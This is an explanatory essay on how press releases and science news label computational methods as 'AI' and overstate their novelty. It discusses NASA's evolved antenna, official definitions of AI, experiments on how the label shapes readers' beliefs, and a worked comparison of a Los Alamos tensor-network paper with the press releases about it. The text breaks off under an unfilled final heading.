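# How science news overstates the novelty of AI methods, and how to check the claims

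## What "AI" can mean in a research announcement

Research announcements and the news stories about them often credit artificial intelligence (AI) with a discovery, a design or a proof. The label covers very different methods. Some are machine learning, which fits a model's adjustable numbers to data so that the model can predict or generate new cases. Others are conventional computational methods, such as simulation, numerical integration, optimisation or regression, which were established before today's AI systems and which researchers usually don't call AI. Announcements also call methods and results new when prior work (earlier publications, databases or products) already contains them. AI systems do now produce results that nobody had before, and readers who have learned to distrust the label can make the opposite error of dismissing them.

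Many of these stories start from a press release, the announcement that a university, laboratory, journal or company writes for journalists. NASA issued one in the run-up to a launch then planned for 2005. The version that SpaceNews carried opens with "artificial intelligence (AI) software" that had designed an antenna for three satellites, each no bigger than a television set. Shortened to a headline, that is "AI designs space antenna", which has the same form as "AI discovers antibiotic" or "AI proves theorem". Four claims sit inside a sentence like this:

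1. The method is AI.
2. The method is new (method novelty).
3. The result is new (result novelty): nobody knew of this proof, compound or design before.
4. The AI produced the result, and not the people who built and ran it.

An announcement can suggest that the method is AI, that it did the work itself, and that the result is new. Any one of these can be true when the others are false. A language model that re-derives a published theorem without help is AI and did the work itself, but the theorem is old. A simulation technique from the 1970s can find a material that no one has ever made.

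NASA designed its antenna with an evolutionary search. *'Borg' Computer Collective Designs NASA Space Antenna*, a later NASA release carried by SpaceRef, says the computers began with random shapes, refined them over many rounds and finished an initial design in about ten hours. The project lead, Jason Lohn, said the software had examined millions of candidates. Whether this method counts as AI depends on the definition. The method probably wasn't new, since engineers had been using evolutionary algorithms for decades. The antenna design is more likely to have been new, because the requirements were peculiar to one mission and the search started from random shapes.

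It is harder to say who produced the design. NASA's scientists spent two years developing the software, as the release disclosed a few lines below its opening. Engineers chose the evolutionary technique, its parameters and the basic form of the antenna, a single wire, so the program searched only among designs that people had allowed. *Computer-Automated Evolution of Spacecraft X-Band Antennas*, a NASA technical summary, reports that the team had already built two antennas, the best from each of two algorithms, when the mission's requirements changed during testing. The team then adjusted the algorithms slightly, mostly in the fitness functions, the formulas that score a design. The program therefore found a shape that scored well by criteria people had chosen. "AI designed it" is a defensible summary, but a reader would not guess from it how the work was divided.

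### The kinds of method that get the label

Six kinds of method account for most of what announcements call AI, and all six could be put to work on the antenna.

A simulation takes one antenna shape, numerically solves the known equations of electromagnetism for it, and calculates how the antenna would radiate. It doesn't propose the shape, which a person or another program has to supply.

Optimisation means searching for the settings that make a chosen score as good as possible. In the gradient-based version, an engineer describes the antenna as a list of numbers *x* (lengths and bend angles) and defines a score *f*(*x*), which the simulation supplies. The program works out the gradient ∇*f*(*x*), the direction in which the score rises fastest, and takes a small step that way:

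*x*(new) = *x* + η∇*f*(*x*)

where η sets the size of the step. It repeats this until no small step helps. The method climbs whichever hill it started on, which may not be the highest, so users commonly run it from many starting points. News reports have credited AI with gravitational-wave detector designs that came out of this kind of search.

Evolutionary search keeps a population of designs, scores each one, discards the poor ones, and makes new designs by randomly altering or combining the survivors. It needs no gradient, so it suits problems where a small change to a design can change the score abruptly, or where designs can't naturally be described by continuous numbers.

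Regression fits a formula to data. Given measurements from a hundred existing antennas, an analyst might assume that signal strength equals *a* + *b* × length, and have the computer find the *a* and *b* that minimize the sum of squared errors. A neural network does a similar job with far more adjustable numbers, called weights, arranged in layers. This lets it fit relationships that nobody could write a formula for. An engineer could train one on thousands of antenna shapes and the simulator's results for each, and it would then estimate the performance of a new shape much faster than the simulator could.

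The newest kind of AI is the language-model agent. A language model is a machine-learning model trained on large amounts of text, like the ones behind chatbots. An agent is a language model connected to tools that it can use over many steps. Given the antenna specification, an agent might write its own search program, run the simulator, read the output and revise the program.

| Method | What people write by hand | What the method learns from data | What it searches |
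|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | The equations and the numerical scheme for solving them | Nothing, apart from a few measured constants | Nothing |
| Gradient-based optimisation | The score and the list of adjustable settings | Nothing | The settings, by following the slope of the score |
| Evolutionary search | The score, the encoding of a design, the rules for altering and selecting designs | Nothing | The designs, by random variation and selection |
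| Regression | The form of the formula | A handful of coefficients | The coefficients, often by direct calculation |
| Neural network | The layout of the layers and the training procedure | Thousands to billions of weights | The weights, during training |
| Language-model agent | The instructions, the tools and often a program that scores the output | The weights of the underlying language model | Candidate texts, programs or proofs |

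The boundaries between these categories are less clear than they look in the table. Training a neural network is itself gradient-based optimisation. The program adjusts the weights in whatever direction reduces the error. The arithmetic is much the same as for adjusting the bend angles of an antenna, but the program is adjusting a predictive model instead of a design. Anyone who counts machine learning as AI but excludes optimisation has to base the distinction on what the numbers are used for.

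Projects also combine these methods in layers, and "AI" can then refer to any layer. *The new AI for science is different*, an essay by a climate scientist, uses the example of solving a differential equation. It was written a few weeks after Google released AlphaEvolve, a language-model system for discovering algorithms. A traditional numerical solver computes the solution from the equation. The usual AI approach in applied fields is to run that solver many times, collect pairs of starting conditions and final states, and train a neural network to predict one from the other. Weather networks of this type take a map of the atmosphere and predict the map for a later time, often six hours ahead. In the newer approach, a language model writes an algorithm that solves the equation, and the algorithm may be just like one a human mathematician would have written, with provable guarantees.

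The headline "AI solves equation" could describe the trained network or the algorithm from the language model, and it is sometimes used for the solver too. Each needs to be checked differently. The trained network gives approximate answers that few people can interpret, so most of the evidence for it is how well it does on cases outside its training data. People can read and test the algorithm from the language model, and try to prove that it works. The essay's example is a rule that AlphaEvolve found for scheduling jobs on Google's computers. AI discovered the rule, but the rule itself is a conventional heuristic, which engineers could reportedly interpret and debug. The essay concludes that "artificial intelligence" is becoming too broad a category to be useful.

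### Why no definition settles the matter

The term "artificial intelligence" was broad from the start. It comes from *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, dated 31 August 1955, in which McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) asked for funding for ten people to work for two months. They worked from the conjecture that every feature of intelligence could be described precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. The topics they listed under the term were programming computers, language, "neuron nets", a theory of how much calculation a problem needs, self-improvement, abstraction, and the role of randomness in creativity.

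Neuron nets are the ancestors of today's neural networks, but the item on calculation concerns search. When a machine can check a proposed answer to a problem, one way to solve the problem is to try every possible answer in order. The item is about how to measure the inefficiency of this method. The founding list included both learning and search, so restricting "AI" to systems that learn from data excludes part of that list.

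A* (pronounced "A star") is a route-finding algorithm that came out of work in the 1960s on Shakey, a robot at the Stanford Research Institute that had to move around obstacles. At each step it picks the option with the smallest value of *g* + *h*, where *g* is the cost of the path so far and *h* is an estimate of the cost still to come. It does not learn from data. Procaccia (2019), in *Beware of Geeks Bearing AI Gifts*, reports that academics count A* among the most fundamental tools in AI, even though it makes each choice by adding two numbers. He concedes that the function supplying the estimate can be as complicated as one likes. By his account, machine learning is one of about a dozen areas of AI, and many people mistake it for the whole field.

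After McDonald's paid $300 million for Dynamic Yield, a company widely known for "AI-powered" technology, Dynamic Yield's former head of content wrote that its platform had nothing to do with AI. In response, Procaccia acknowledged that deliberately misleading marketing exists around every fashionable technology, but argued that the term "AI" was broad long before the current hype. Procaccia considers it "a bit of a misnomer" but still a meaningful name for a field whose areas share a vocabulary and borrow techniques from one another.

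The linguist Emily Bender (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence*, an encyclopedia article, that the term "AI" does not refer to a coherent set of technologies and never has. She reads the 1955 coinage as marketing, because the proposers needed a name for diverse problems that would appeal to a funder and set their work apart from cybernetics, Norbert Wiener's neighbouring field. Bender lists what now goes under the name, including systems that calculate protein shapes, choose chess moves, translate, transcribe speech, recommend products, match photographs of faces and generate text. Grouping these separate systems, built for separate purposes, suggests that one flexible technology does all of this. It also lets a seller of one system benefit from the impression that fluent chatbots make. Researchers have tested in experiments how far readers carry that impression over to other systems.

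The claim about motive is an interpretation, since the proposal gives only intellectual reasons. The claim about separateness is weaker than it was a few years ago, because a single language model can now do several of the things on Bender's list, such as translate, write programs and play passable chess. The protein example still holds, and a reader of an announcement who learns only that "AI" found a compound still cannot tell whether the researchers used a model related to those behind chatbots or a purpose-built statistical model. Bender and Procaccia disagree about whether the word refers to anything, but they give nearly the same advice. Bender holds that a discussion of AI may be incoherent unless the participants define the term for the purpose at hand. Procaccia wants investors and journalists to make companies explain where their technology fits in the field.

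People also stop calling a technique AI once it works and they are used to it. AI100's *Defining AI*, from the 2016 report of a long-running Stanford study of the field, calls this the "AI effect". For example, OECD's *What is AI?*, a post on the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development's definition of AI for governments, notes that the public no longer thinks of optical character recognition, which turns a scanned page into editable text, as AI, although it uses textbook AI methods. Money and fashion also affect what gets called AI. Bender records that during the "AI winters", when funding dried up, researchers kept working on the same practical problems, often without using the name. The same program could therefore be called AI in one decade, engineering in the next, and AI again when funding returned. A sceptic who dismisses a result as "just search" is following this habit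 as much as any evidence.

Scholars have still proposed ways to decide what counts as AI. In *An Operational Definition (Annotated)*, another part of the Stanford report, Stone, Brooks and Brynjolfsson allow that AI can be defined as what AI researchers do, but this is of little help to a newsroom. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whom Bender quotes, offer more usable criteria. They ask whether a human would need creative effort or training to do the task, whether the system's behaviour emerged indirectly instead of being written into the code, and whether the system acts with some autonomy and flexibility. NASA's antenna program meets the first two criteria, since antenna design takes training and no programmer specified the final shape. Its autonomy was limited, though it ran for hours unattended.

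### The official definitions

Governments needed a firmer definition because legal duties depend on it. The OECD defines an "AI system" rather than "AI" itself. Under its 2023 revision, an AI system runs on a machine, has stated or implied objectives, and infers from its input how to produce an output, such as a prediction, recommendation, decision or piece of content, that can affect the physical world or a virtual one. Systems vary in how autonomous they are and how much they adapt after deployment. The definition is deliberately broad. In a post about it, the OECD lists planning algorithms and dynamic programming, an optimisation technique from the 1950s, as examples of systems with explicit objectives. It also discusses Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, as an AI system whose good moves came from reasoning ahead, and acknowledges that there is "no clear red line" between AI and everything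 else.

The European Union's AI Act uses almost the same wording in its Article 3(1). To explain it, the Commission drew up guidelines, and these do attempt to draw a line. It first published them on 6 February 2025, and in the accompanying notice, *The Commission publishes guidelines on AI system definition* (2025), it undertook to update them as necessary. The version it formally adopted on 29 July 2025, the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), makes the capacity to infer the decisive condition. It then places four groups of systems outside the definition:

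- Systems that improve, speed up or approximate established optimisation methods. The Commission counts linear and logistic regression among those methods, and says that long-settled use is one sign that a system does no more than basic data processing.
- Basic data processing, such as sorting a database, working in an ordinary spreadsheet, testing a hypothesis statistically or charting sales.
- Classical heuristics, which apply predefined rules or trial and error without learning from data. The example is a chess program that looks ahead with the minimax algorithm (choose the move whose worst outcome is least bad) and scores positions by a hand-written formula.
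- Simple prediction, where a basic statistical rule would perform as well. Forecasting tomorrow's temperature as last week's average is one of the examples.

The Commission's first group includes physics programs that use machine learning to approximate computationally demanding steps, such as the behaviour of clouds in a weather model. This would surprise a science reporter, because those programs use real trained models and a university would very likely announce them as AI. The example does not cover a network that produces the whole forecast by itself.

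The text is also inconsistent. It lists "search and optimisation methods" among the logic- and knowledge-based techniques that count as AI, then excludes a chess program that works on the same principle as Deep Blue, which the OECD treats as AI under a nearly identical definition. NASA's antenna software could be classified either way. It proceeds by trial and error without learning from data, which sounds like a classical heuristic, but it is also plainly a search and optimisation method. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties complained in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025), the day after the text was first published, and the complaint looks fair on these points.

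The guidelines were still current in the autumn of 2026. The Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published that May, refers readers to the July 2025 text for the meaning of "AI system". The Digital Omnibus, a July 2026 regulation that amended much else in the Act, did not change the definition, as the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. In October, the Commission's general page on the law, *AI Act*, still directed readers to the guidelines.

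Press officers and journalists cannot cite any of this as a ruling. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority. The European Commission warns against applying the definition mechanically and says that no exhaustive list of what falls inside or outside it is possible. The Act also exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research, which includes much of the software behind research announcements. The Commission wrote the guidelines to clarify who has to comply with a product law, not to judge whether a headline fairly describes how someone found a molecule.

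### Naming the method

A workable rule is to name the specific method and treat "AI" as a claim that needs detail before it can be judged true or false. The detail needed is what the table lists: what people wrote by hand, what the system learned from data, what it searched, and, if a project stacks several methods, which layer "AI" refers to. The antenna, for example, came from an evolutionary search over single-wire shapes. The search scored the shapes with fitness functions that NASA's engineers wrote and later revised, and it did not learn from data. A reader who knows this won't be misled, whether or not the method is called AI.

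The rule applies to sceptics too. Showing that a program was "only" an evolutionary search may refute a claim that the method is new, but it doesn't settle whether that antenna was new or any good.

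## What readers infer when a method is called AI

Someone who reads only "AI designs space antenna" has to guess at the method. They will probably guess from the AI they know, which for many people is now a chatbot. The guess can go wrong in at least five ways, and for NASA's antenna all five beliefs would be false:

- The program understood something, or read about the problem. NASA's software had no information about what a satellite is for.
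- The program would work on other problems. A different kind of problem would have needed a new encoding and a new score.
- The program acted without people. Engineers decided what it searched and how it scored designs.
- The technique is recent. Evolutionary search was already decades old.
- The result shows progress in chatbots. The search involved no language model, and a better search of this kind would not make chatbots any better.

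*Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), a workshop report, summarises a talk in which the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell explained how people come to hold such beliefs. When a program extracts information from texts, people naturally say that it is "reading", and can then easily assume that it does much the same as a human reader. Mitchell also described treating progress in one narrow area of AI as progress towards general AI as a fallacy. The belief about chatbots is similar to that fallacy.

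Most of these beliefs are true, or nearly true, of some other systems. AlphaEvolve, Google's system for discovering algorithms, is recent, can work on more than one kind of problem, and owes its results partly to progress in the models behind chatbots. Readers would therefore be wrong to assume that every "AI" is an old search program under a new name.

### Ten names for one kind of system

The best evidence on the label's effect comes from research on software that makes or supports decisions, such as screening job applicants. Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2022), in *Look! It’s a Computer Program! It’s an Algorithm! It’s AI!*, collected ten terms that researchers had used for such systems. In their first study, they showed each of 397 people, mostly in the UK, one of the terms without describing a system. Participants then rated statements about it from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly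 agree).

The statements measured six properties, four of which are close to the beliefs above. The human-likeness statements covered, for example, whether the thing has intentions or a mind of its own. The competence statements included one about whether people can use it flexibly for various tasks. The control statements covered whether humans can control it, and one of the three familiarity statements was about whether it is novel. The table gives the average ratings for six of the ten terms, and its last row gives the share of the variation in ratings that depended on which of the ten terms a participant saw.

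| Term | Human-like | Competent | Controllable | Familiar | Complex | Tangible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | 2.39 | 4.01 | 3.52 | 2.98 | 3.76 | 2.89 |
| Machine learning | 2.09 | 3.69 | 3.38 | 2.79 | 3.79 | 2.15 |
| Algorithm | 1.97 | 3.74 | 3.69 | 3.26 | 3.66 | 2.41 |
| Sophisticated statistical model | 1.93 | 3.44 | 3.43 | 2.29 | 3.68 | 2.43 |
| Computer program | 1.76 | 4.10 | 3.91 | 3.80 | 3.51 | 2.91 |
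| Computer | 1.65 | 4.23 | 4.22 | 4.34 | 3.25 | 4.19 |
| Variance explained by term | 14% | 18% | 14% | 44% | 11% | 36% |

"Artificial intelligence" scored highest of the ten terms for human-likeness, and significantly higher than every other term except "decision support system". But its score of 2.39 was below the midpoint of the scale. On average, participants disagreed that AI has a mind or intentions, though less firmly than they did for a computer program. This only weakly supports the idea that the label makes most readers think a program understands what it is doing.

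On competence, "artificial intelligence" scored more than half a point higher than "sophisticated statistical model", and it also scored higher than "algorithm" and "machine learning". But the plainest terms, "computer" and "computer program", scored at least as high as "artificial intelligence". Going by these averages, writing "computer program" instead of "AI" makes a system sound less human without making it sound less capable.

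Participants thought humans had less control over AI than over a computer or a computer program, but the difference from "algorithm" or "statistical model" was not significant. The items asked whether people can control the system, not how much of the work they did. Langer and colleagues suggest that someone might call a system AI to make it sound complex and novel, but their data support this only in comparison with everyday words. Participants found "sophisticated statistical model" less familiar than "artificial intelligence", although statistical models are much older, and rated the two terms about equally complex.

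The percentages in the last row cover all ten terms, including "computer" and "robot", so the 44% for familiarity probably owes a lot to everyone having used a computer. They do not measure the effect of replacing "AI" with one particular alternative.

The same participants then judged whether the thing they had rated would do better or worse than a human at thirteen tasks, again on a five-point scale. No term differed significantly from "artificial intelligence", and the largest gap was 0.14 points. By contrast, the gap between the tasks participants thought machines did best (predicting the weather) and worst (diagnosing mental illness) was about 1.8 points. Langer and colleagues think the comparison with people may have hidden an effect, because participants may have reduced every term to "not a human". Another possibility is that the label affects people's general impression but matters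 less once they think about a specific job.

### Trust and fairness

In a second study, 622 people read a short scenario about a worker called Chris. In one version, Chris works in a factory and is assigned a machine part to check. In the other, he works in customer service and is evaluated on recordings of his calls. The decision-maker was either a human manager or a system described by one of six names. Participants rated fairness and trust from 1 to 7.

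When the system evaluated Chris, "artificial intelligence" got the worst ratings of any name. Its average fairness rating was 3.00, compared with 3.74 for "algorithm", 4.05 for "sophisticated statistical model" and 5.80 for the manager. The average trust ratings, in the same order, were 2.48, 3.06, 3.67 and 4.61. When the system only assigned maintenance work, the name mattered much less, and "sophisticated statistical model" came last for both fairness and trust. Its average trust rating was 4.60, compared with 4.94 for "artificial intelligence". The name had no significant effect in either scenario on a third measure, a seven-item scale of procedural justice.

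The label "AI" can therefore make a system sound more capable than a statistical model but also less fit to judge an employee. The scenarios came from an earlier experiment by Lee, who used only the word "algorithm" and found that people trusted algorithms and managers about equally to assign work. Langer and colleagues reproduced that finding when they wrote "computer program" or "robot". When they wrote "artificial intelligence", "algorithm", "automated system" or "sophisticated statistical model", people trusted the manager significantly more. The choice of term could have determined whether Lee's result appeared to replicate.

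These are self-reported ratings from paid online participants, and none of them concern science news. They also predate the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, which may have changed what people think of when they read "AI".

### Human-like wording

Critics of AI coverage object to the label "AI" and also to wording that says a model "thinks" or "decides". Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested whether such wording changes opinions. They took excerpts from published articles about language models and about recommendation systems, which suggest what to watch or buy, and edited each set into a human-like version and a plain one. For example, the human-like text said that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the plain text referred to "the mechanisms behind them".

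The experiment ran in the first half of 2026 with 815 people in the United States. In it, 718 people read seven or eight pages in one of the two styles, and the other 97 read articles warning of catastrophe from AI. Before and after reading, everyone answered questions about who is to blame when AI causes harm, whether people could lose control of it, whether it will replace human workers, how well safety testing works, and whether AI is good for society.

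Hou and colleagues analysed the answers with Bayes factors, which measure how many times more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under another. Unlike an ordinary significance test, a Bayes factor can provide evidence that an effect is absent or very small. For twelve of the thirteen outcomes, the combined data for both technologies favoured the hypothesis that the wording made no difference. The result for the thirteenth, on whether AI will match human teachers, was inconclusive. The catastrophe articles did change minds. The Bayes factor was about 147,000 in favour of a shift in views of AI's effect on society, and about 37 in favour of a loss of confidence in safety testing.

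The study included the catastrophe articles to show that one reading session can change opinions. They did, but clearly on only two of the thirteen outcomes. The questions for the other outcomes may not be sensitive enough to detect a subtle effect of wording. Hou and colleagues allow that effects could be small or could build up over years of reading.

In *From “AI” to Probabilistic Automation*, Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024) report a similar result from an earlier experiment on trust. They invented eight pairs of products, such as two legal advisers or two personal assistants, and wrote a human-like and a plain sales pitch for each product. For each pair, the 954 participants saw one product pitched in each style and chose the one they would trust more. When choosing for themselves as users, they picked the product with the human-like pitch in 2,544 of 4,985 choices, or 51%, which is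 not significantly different from the half expected if style made no difference. Human-like wording helped the recommendation systems and the personal assistants and hurt one of the legal advisers, but with this many comparisons, a few such differences could be chance.

Some of the plain pitches also dropped the label. In the pitch for Cameron, one of the personal assistants, "powered by artificial intelligence" became "powered by automatic pattern matching". One participant who chose the plain version wrote that they would trust Cameron with their data more than any AI. Another preferred a legal adviser because they thought it did not use neural networks, but the plain pitch had just called them "weighted networks". Inie and colleagues could not measure how common such mistakes were because comments were optional. Still, removing the word "AI" can also mislead readers, by making them think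 the system isn't AI.

### Whether the findings conflict

The findings mostly don't conflict, because the experiments changed different things. Langer and colleagues changed the term and, in their first study, told participants nothing else. Hou and colleagues changed the style of the text around the term, but their survey asked about AI by name, so every participant saw the label. Inie and colleagues sometimes changed the term, but always together with other wording, so their data can't separate the effects of the two.

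The studies also measured different outcomes. Langer and colleagues asked what kind of thing the term refers to. Hou and colleagues asked mainly about AI's place in society, where most people already have opinions that a few verbs are unlikely to change. They asked nothing about what a particular program had understood or how much of the work people had done. Inie and colleagues made participants pick one of two products, so a person who distrusted both had to choose the one they distrusted less, and several wrote that they had done so.

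A name may matter most when a reader has little other information, which would fit all three sets of results. Langer and colleagues suggest that concrete information, such as a system's accuracy in testing, would weaken the effect of the term, though they did not test this. If they are right, the term influences readers more in a headline than in an article that describes the method. It would also have more influence on the many people who read only the headline.

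### Wishful mnemonics and glosslighting

The worry about names long predates chatbots, and it began with the names researchers use among themselves. McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, criticised AI programmers for giving parts of their programs names like UNDERSTAND and GOAL, which don't affect how the computer runs the code. He called these names "wishful mnemonics". They are mnemonics because they remind the programmer what a piece of code is for, and they are wishful when they name an ability that nobody has yet shown the code to have.

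McDermott thought the programmer was most likely to be fooled by a program's name. A researcher who tries to write a program that understands, and calls the first attempt UNDERSTAND, has assumed that it succeeds. He suggested naming the code something like G0034 instead, and then seeing whether anyone could still be convinced that it implements some part of understanding.

The same test works on a headline. A reader who sees "G0034 designs space antenna" would have to read the article to find out what G0034 did. They would learn that it ran an evolutionary search, which is designing in some sense of the word but gives no reason to think the program understood antennas.

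In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Mitchell (2021) extended the criticism to benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare systems. Researchers name many of these after the human skill they hope to measure, and reporters then write headlines such as "Computers are getting better than humans at reading" when a program scores well. Language models have since become far better at reading tasks than the programs of that time, but reporters were still wrong to infer a general skill from a narrow test.

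LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026) coined the word "glosslighting", from "glossary" and "gaslight", in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, which is concerned with the public as well as programmers. Glosslighting means using a technical term in a way that evokes its everyday associations, while keeping the option of falling back on the technical definition if someone objects. One of their examples is a well-known paper on chain-of-thought prompting, in which a language model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. The text leaves open whether the model is actually reasoning, but the title says that the technique "elicits reasoning". On their account, a speaker can be glosslighting without intending to deceive anyone, as long as the misunderstanding was foreseeable.

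LaCroix and colleagues include the name "artificial intelligence" in this criticism. They argue that the word "intelligence" invites comparison with people, although researchers have never agreed on a definition of it. As a name for a research method, though, "AI" only partly fits the definition of glosslighting. It has everyday associations but no narrow technical meaning to fall back on, because expert definitions of AI are broader than the everyday idea. A press officer challenged over "AI designs space antenna" would reply, correctly, that AI has long included search methods. This reply relies on a broader meaning instead of a narrower one, but it leaves the reader no better informed, so its effect is much the same as that of glosslighting.

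How well a writer can foresee what readers will infer from "AI" depends on the date. An engineer who called evolutionary search AI in 2004, long before ChatGPT, was using the field's ordinary vocabulary, but someone who puts the word in a headline in 2026 can expect many readers to think of chatbots. Even so, LaCroix and colleagues go too far in calling human-like interpretations by non-experts "virtually guaranteed". They argue from examples and the philosophy of language, and the experiments suggest a weaker effect, since the average participant in Langer's first study denied that AI has a mind. A better objection to calling a method "AI" is that the name is vague, which is a problem even for readers who never compare the program to a person.

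The argument can also lead readers to dismiss results that are new. LaCroix and colleagues describe "agentic AI" as largely a new name for an old design, a loop that now calls a language model. The loop is old, but the language model is new, and what an agent can do depends heavily on that model. The age of the loop therefore doesn't help much in judging whether an agent's result is new.

### The missing experiment

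A brief search of preprints turned up no experiment in which researchers changed only the name of the method in a science news story and asked readers what they believed about the work, though one may exist elsewhere. The nearest studies concern who wrote a text, not how readers understand a discovery that a story credits to AI. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) is about labels telling readers that AI produced what they are reading. *From Complexity to Clarity* (2024) compares summaries of scientific papers by GPT, OpenAI's language model, with summaries from the journal *PNAS*. Readers liked GPT's summaries better and were less inclined to think that AI had written them.

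The belief about chatbots has the least evidence of the five. Langer and colleagues didn't ask about it, and anecdotes, such as readers' confusion over a Quanta article on AI-designed physics experiments, can't show how common it is.

The missing experiment would not cost much. Langer and colleagues paid the 417 people in their first study, before exclusions, £1.27 each, or about £530 in total. A researcher could give readers the same story about the antenna but vary whether it credits the design to "AI", "an evolutionary search", "a computer program" or "a language model". Some readers would see only the headline and others the whole article, to test whether details in the text correct the impression the label gives. Readers should be asked factual questions, such as whether the program had used any text and how long people had worked on it. A second story, about a result that a language-model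 agent produced largely by itself, would show how many readers wrongly attributed it to conventional software.

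## Tracing a claim from the headline back to the paper

Readers can often correct a wrong impression themselves, because most science stories come from a paper and a press release that anyone can look up. They don't need expertise in the subject to compare the headline with these two documents and notice, for example, that "AI" appears in the headline but not in the paper.

The check has five steps:

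1. Find the paper. Releases usually end with its title and its DOI, a permanent identifier that leads to the journal's page. If the journal charges for access, look for a preprint, the free version that authors post themselves. The two can differ, so note the date of each.
2. Find the release. If the byline names a university instead of a reporter, the story is probably the release, perhaps lightly edited. If not, searching the web for a quotation from the story will often turn up the original.
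3. Split the headline into separate claims. For each one, copy the exact wording from the paper, the release and the story into three columns.
4. Mark every word that someone added, every number that changed or moved to a different task, and every limit that disappeared.
5. For each number, work out which task it measures, in what unit, and what the researchers compared it with.

In March 2026, ScienceDaily ran a headline crediting "THOR AI" with solving a 100-year-old physics problem in seconds. The work came from the US government's Los Alamos National Laboratory and the University of New Mexico. The paper behind the headline, *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality* (Truong, Nebgen and colleagues, 2025), presents a faster way to calculate some properties of crystals.

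### What the researchers did

The old problem is the configurational integral, which physicists use to get from the forces between atoms to properties such as pressure:

*Z* = ∫ exp(−*U*(*q*)/*kT*) d*q*

Here *q* is the list of every atom's coordinates, *U*(*q*) is the potential energy of that arrangement, *T* is the temperature and *k* is a constant. Each arrangement has a weight, which is larger when the energy is lower, and *Z* is the sum of the weights. The energy and pressure of the material follow from how *Z* changes with temperature and volume.

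The integral is hard to calculate because the atoms have so many possible arrangements. Each atom has three coordinates, so even 34 atoms have more than a hundred. Trying 100 values for each of 100 coordinates means calculating 10²⁰⁰ weights. A computer doing a trillion operations a second would need about 10¹⁸⁸ seconds, and the universe is less than 10¹⁸ seconds old. Physicists call this growth in the number of arrangements the "curse of dimensionality". They usually avoid the integral and run molecular dynamics, a simulation that moves the atoms step by step according to the forces on them.

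Truong and colleagues instead treat the weights as a tensor, a table of numbers that can have any number of dimensions. A tensor train approximates one enormous table by a chain of small ones, one for each coordinate. In the simplest kind, called rank 1, each small table is just a list, and the weight of an arrangement is the product of one number from each list. With two coordinates:

*f*(*x*, *y*) ≈ *g*(*x*) × *h*(*y*), so the sum of all *f* ≈ (sum of *g*) × (sum of *h*)

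If each coordinate has 100 values, the sum on the left has 10,000 terms and the two sums on the right have 200 in total. Each extra coordinate increases the saving.

Someone still has to find the lists without filling in the whole table. Oseledets and Tyrtyshnikov published a way to do this in 2010, called TT-cross interpolation, which builds the chain from a small sample of entries. The standard version does badly on crystals. Nearly all the weight lies very close to the arrangement with the lowest energy, and the sampling can miss that peak. Truong and colleagues' contribution was to place the sample where they already knew the peak was. They hold every atom at its position in the crystal, shift one atom along one axis, and record how the weight changes. In a crystal of *N* identical atoms that is equivalent along all three axes, every coordinate gives the same list, so a single list is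 enough:

*Z* ≈ *p* × (*S*/*p*)³ᴺ

where *p* is the weight at the peak and *S* is the sum over the list, adjusted for the spacing of the values. In physical terms, the formula works out how far one atom would stray if all the others stood still, and assumes that every atom does the same independently. Einstein's 1907 model of a solid rests on much the same picture of independently vibrating atoms. The resemblance bears on how new the method is, which comparing the wording of three documents can't settle. A rank-2 version adds a second sampling point, so that the approximation is no longer a simple product.

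The researchers compared their results with molecular dynamics for copper, argon and tin. They calculated energy and pressure for copper and argon. For tin, they calculated the temperature at which one crystal form turns into another, over a range of pressures. The rank-1 formula was good enough for copper and tin, but argon needed rank 2.

One component used machine learning. For argon, a neural network trained on 425 quantum-chemistry calculations supplied the potential energy *U*. The network was an input to the method, and the researchers used it mainly to show that more complicated energy functions need the rank-2 version.

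### The three versions side by side

The preprint is dated 26 July 2025, and *Physical Review Materials* published the paper on 27 August. Los Alamos National Laboratory issued its release, *AI tensor network-based computational framework cracks a 100-year-old physics challenge* (2025), on 15 September. The University of New Mexico published its version (2025) a day later under the same title. In October, SciTechDaily published a partly reworded version, *AI Breakthrough Finally Cracks Century-Old Physics Problem* (2025), with the university in the byline.

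| Claim | Truong and colleagues | Los Alamos National Laboratory | SciTechDaily |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the method is | A "tensor network approach" | "THOR AI framework" | "AI breakthrough", "AI framework" |
| What it solves | Configurational integrals for crystals of identical particles | Configurational integrals and partial differential equations | "once-impossible physics equations" |
| How fast it is | "within seconds"; for tin, about 5 core hours against 2,560 | "in seconds rather than thousands of hours"; "more than 400 times faster" | "within seconds", plus both of the laboratory's figures |
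| How accurate it is | Close agreement with molecular dynamics for three materials | "without loss of accuracy" | "without loss of accuracy" |
| What happens to older methods | Molecular dynamics still supplied the starting structures for tin | The method "replaces century-old simulations" | The same quotation |

The word "AI" first appeared in the laboratory's press release, and news sites could take it from there for their headlines. Truong and colleagues did not use it in the preprint or in the abstract of the journal version. Neither text mentions THOR (Tensors for High-dimensional Object Representation), which is a wider software project. That project may explain the mention of partial differential equations, which it could well handle but which play no part in this paper. The laboratory describes Boian Alexandrov, who led the work, as a "senior AI scientist", and it filed the release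 under the topic "Super Intelligence".

The word "novel" describes the approach in the preprint's abstract, is missing from the journal abstract, and reappears in the press release less than three weeks later.

SciTechDaily itself strengthened some of the wording. In the University of New Mexico's text, Dimiter Petsev, a chemical engineer there, thinks of applying his colleagues' methods to the configurational integral "as a test problem". SciTechDaily cut those words and described the integral as a task physicists had considered impossible.

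### What "in seconds" refers to

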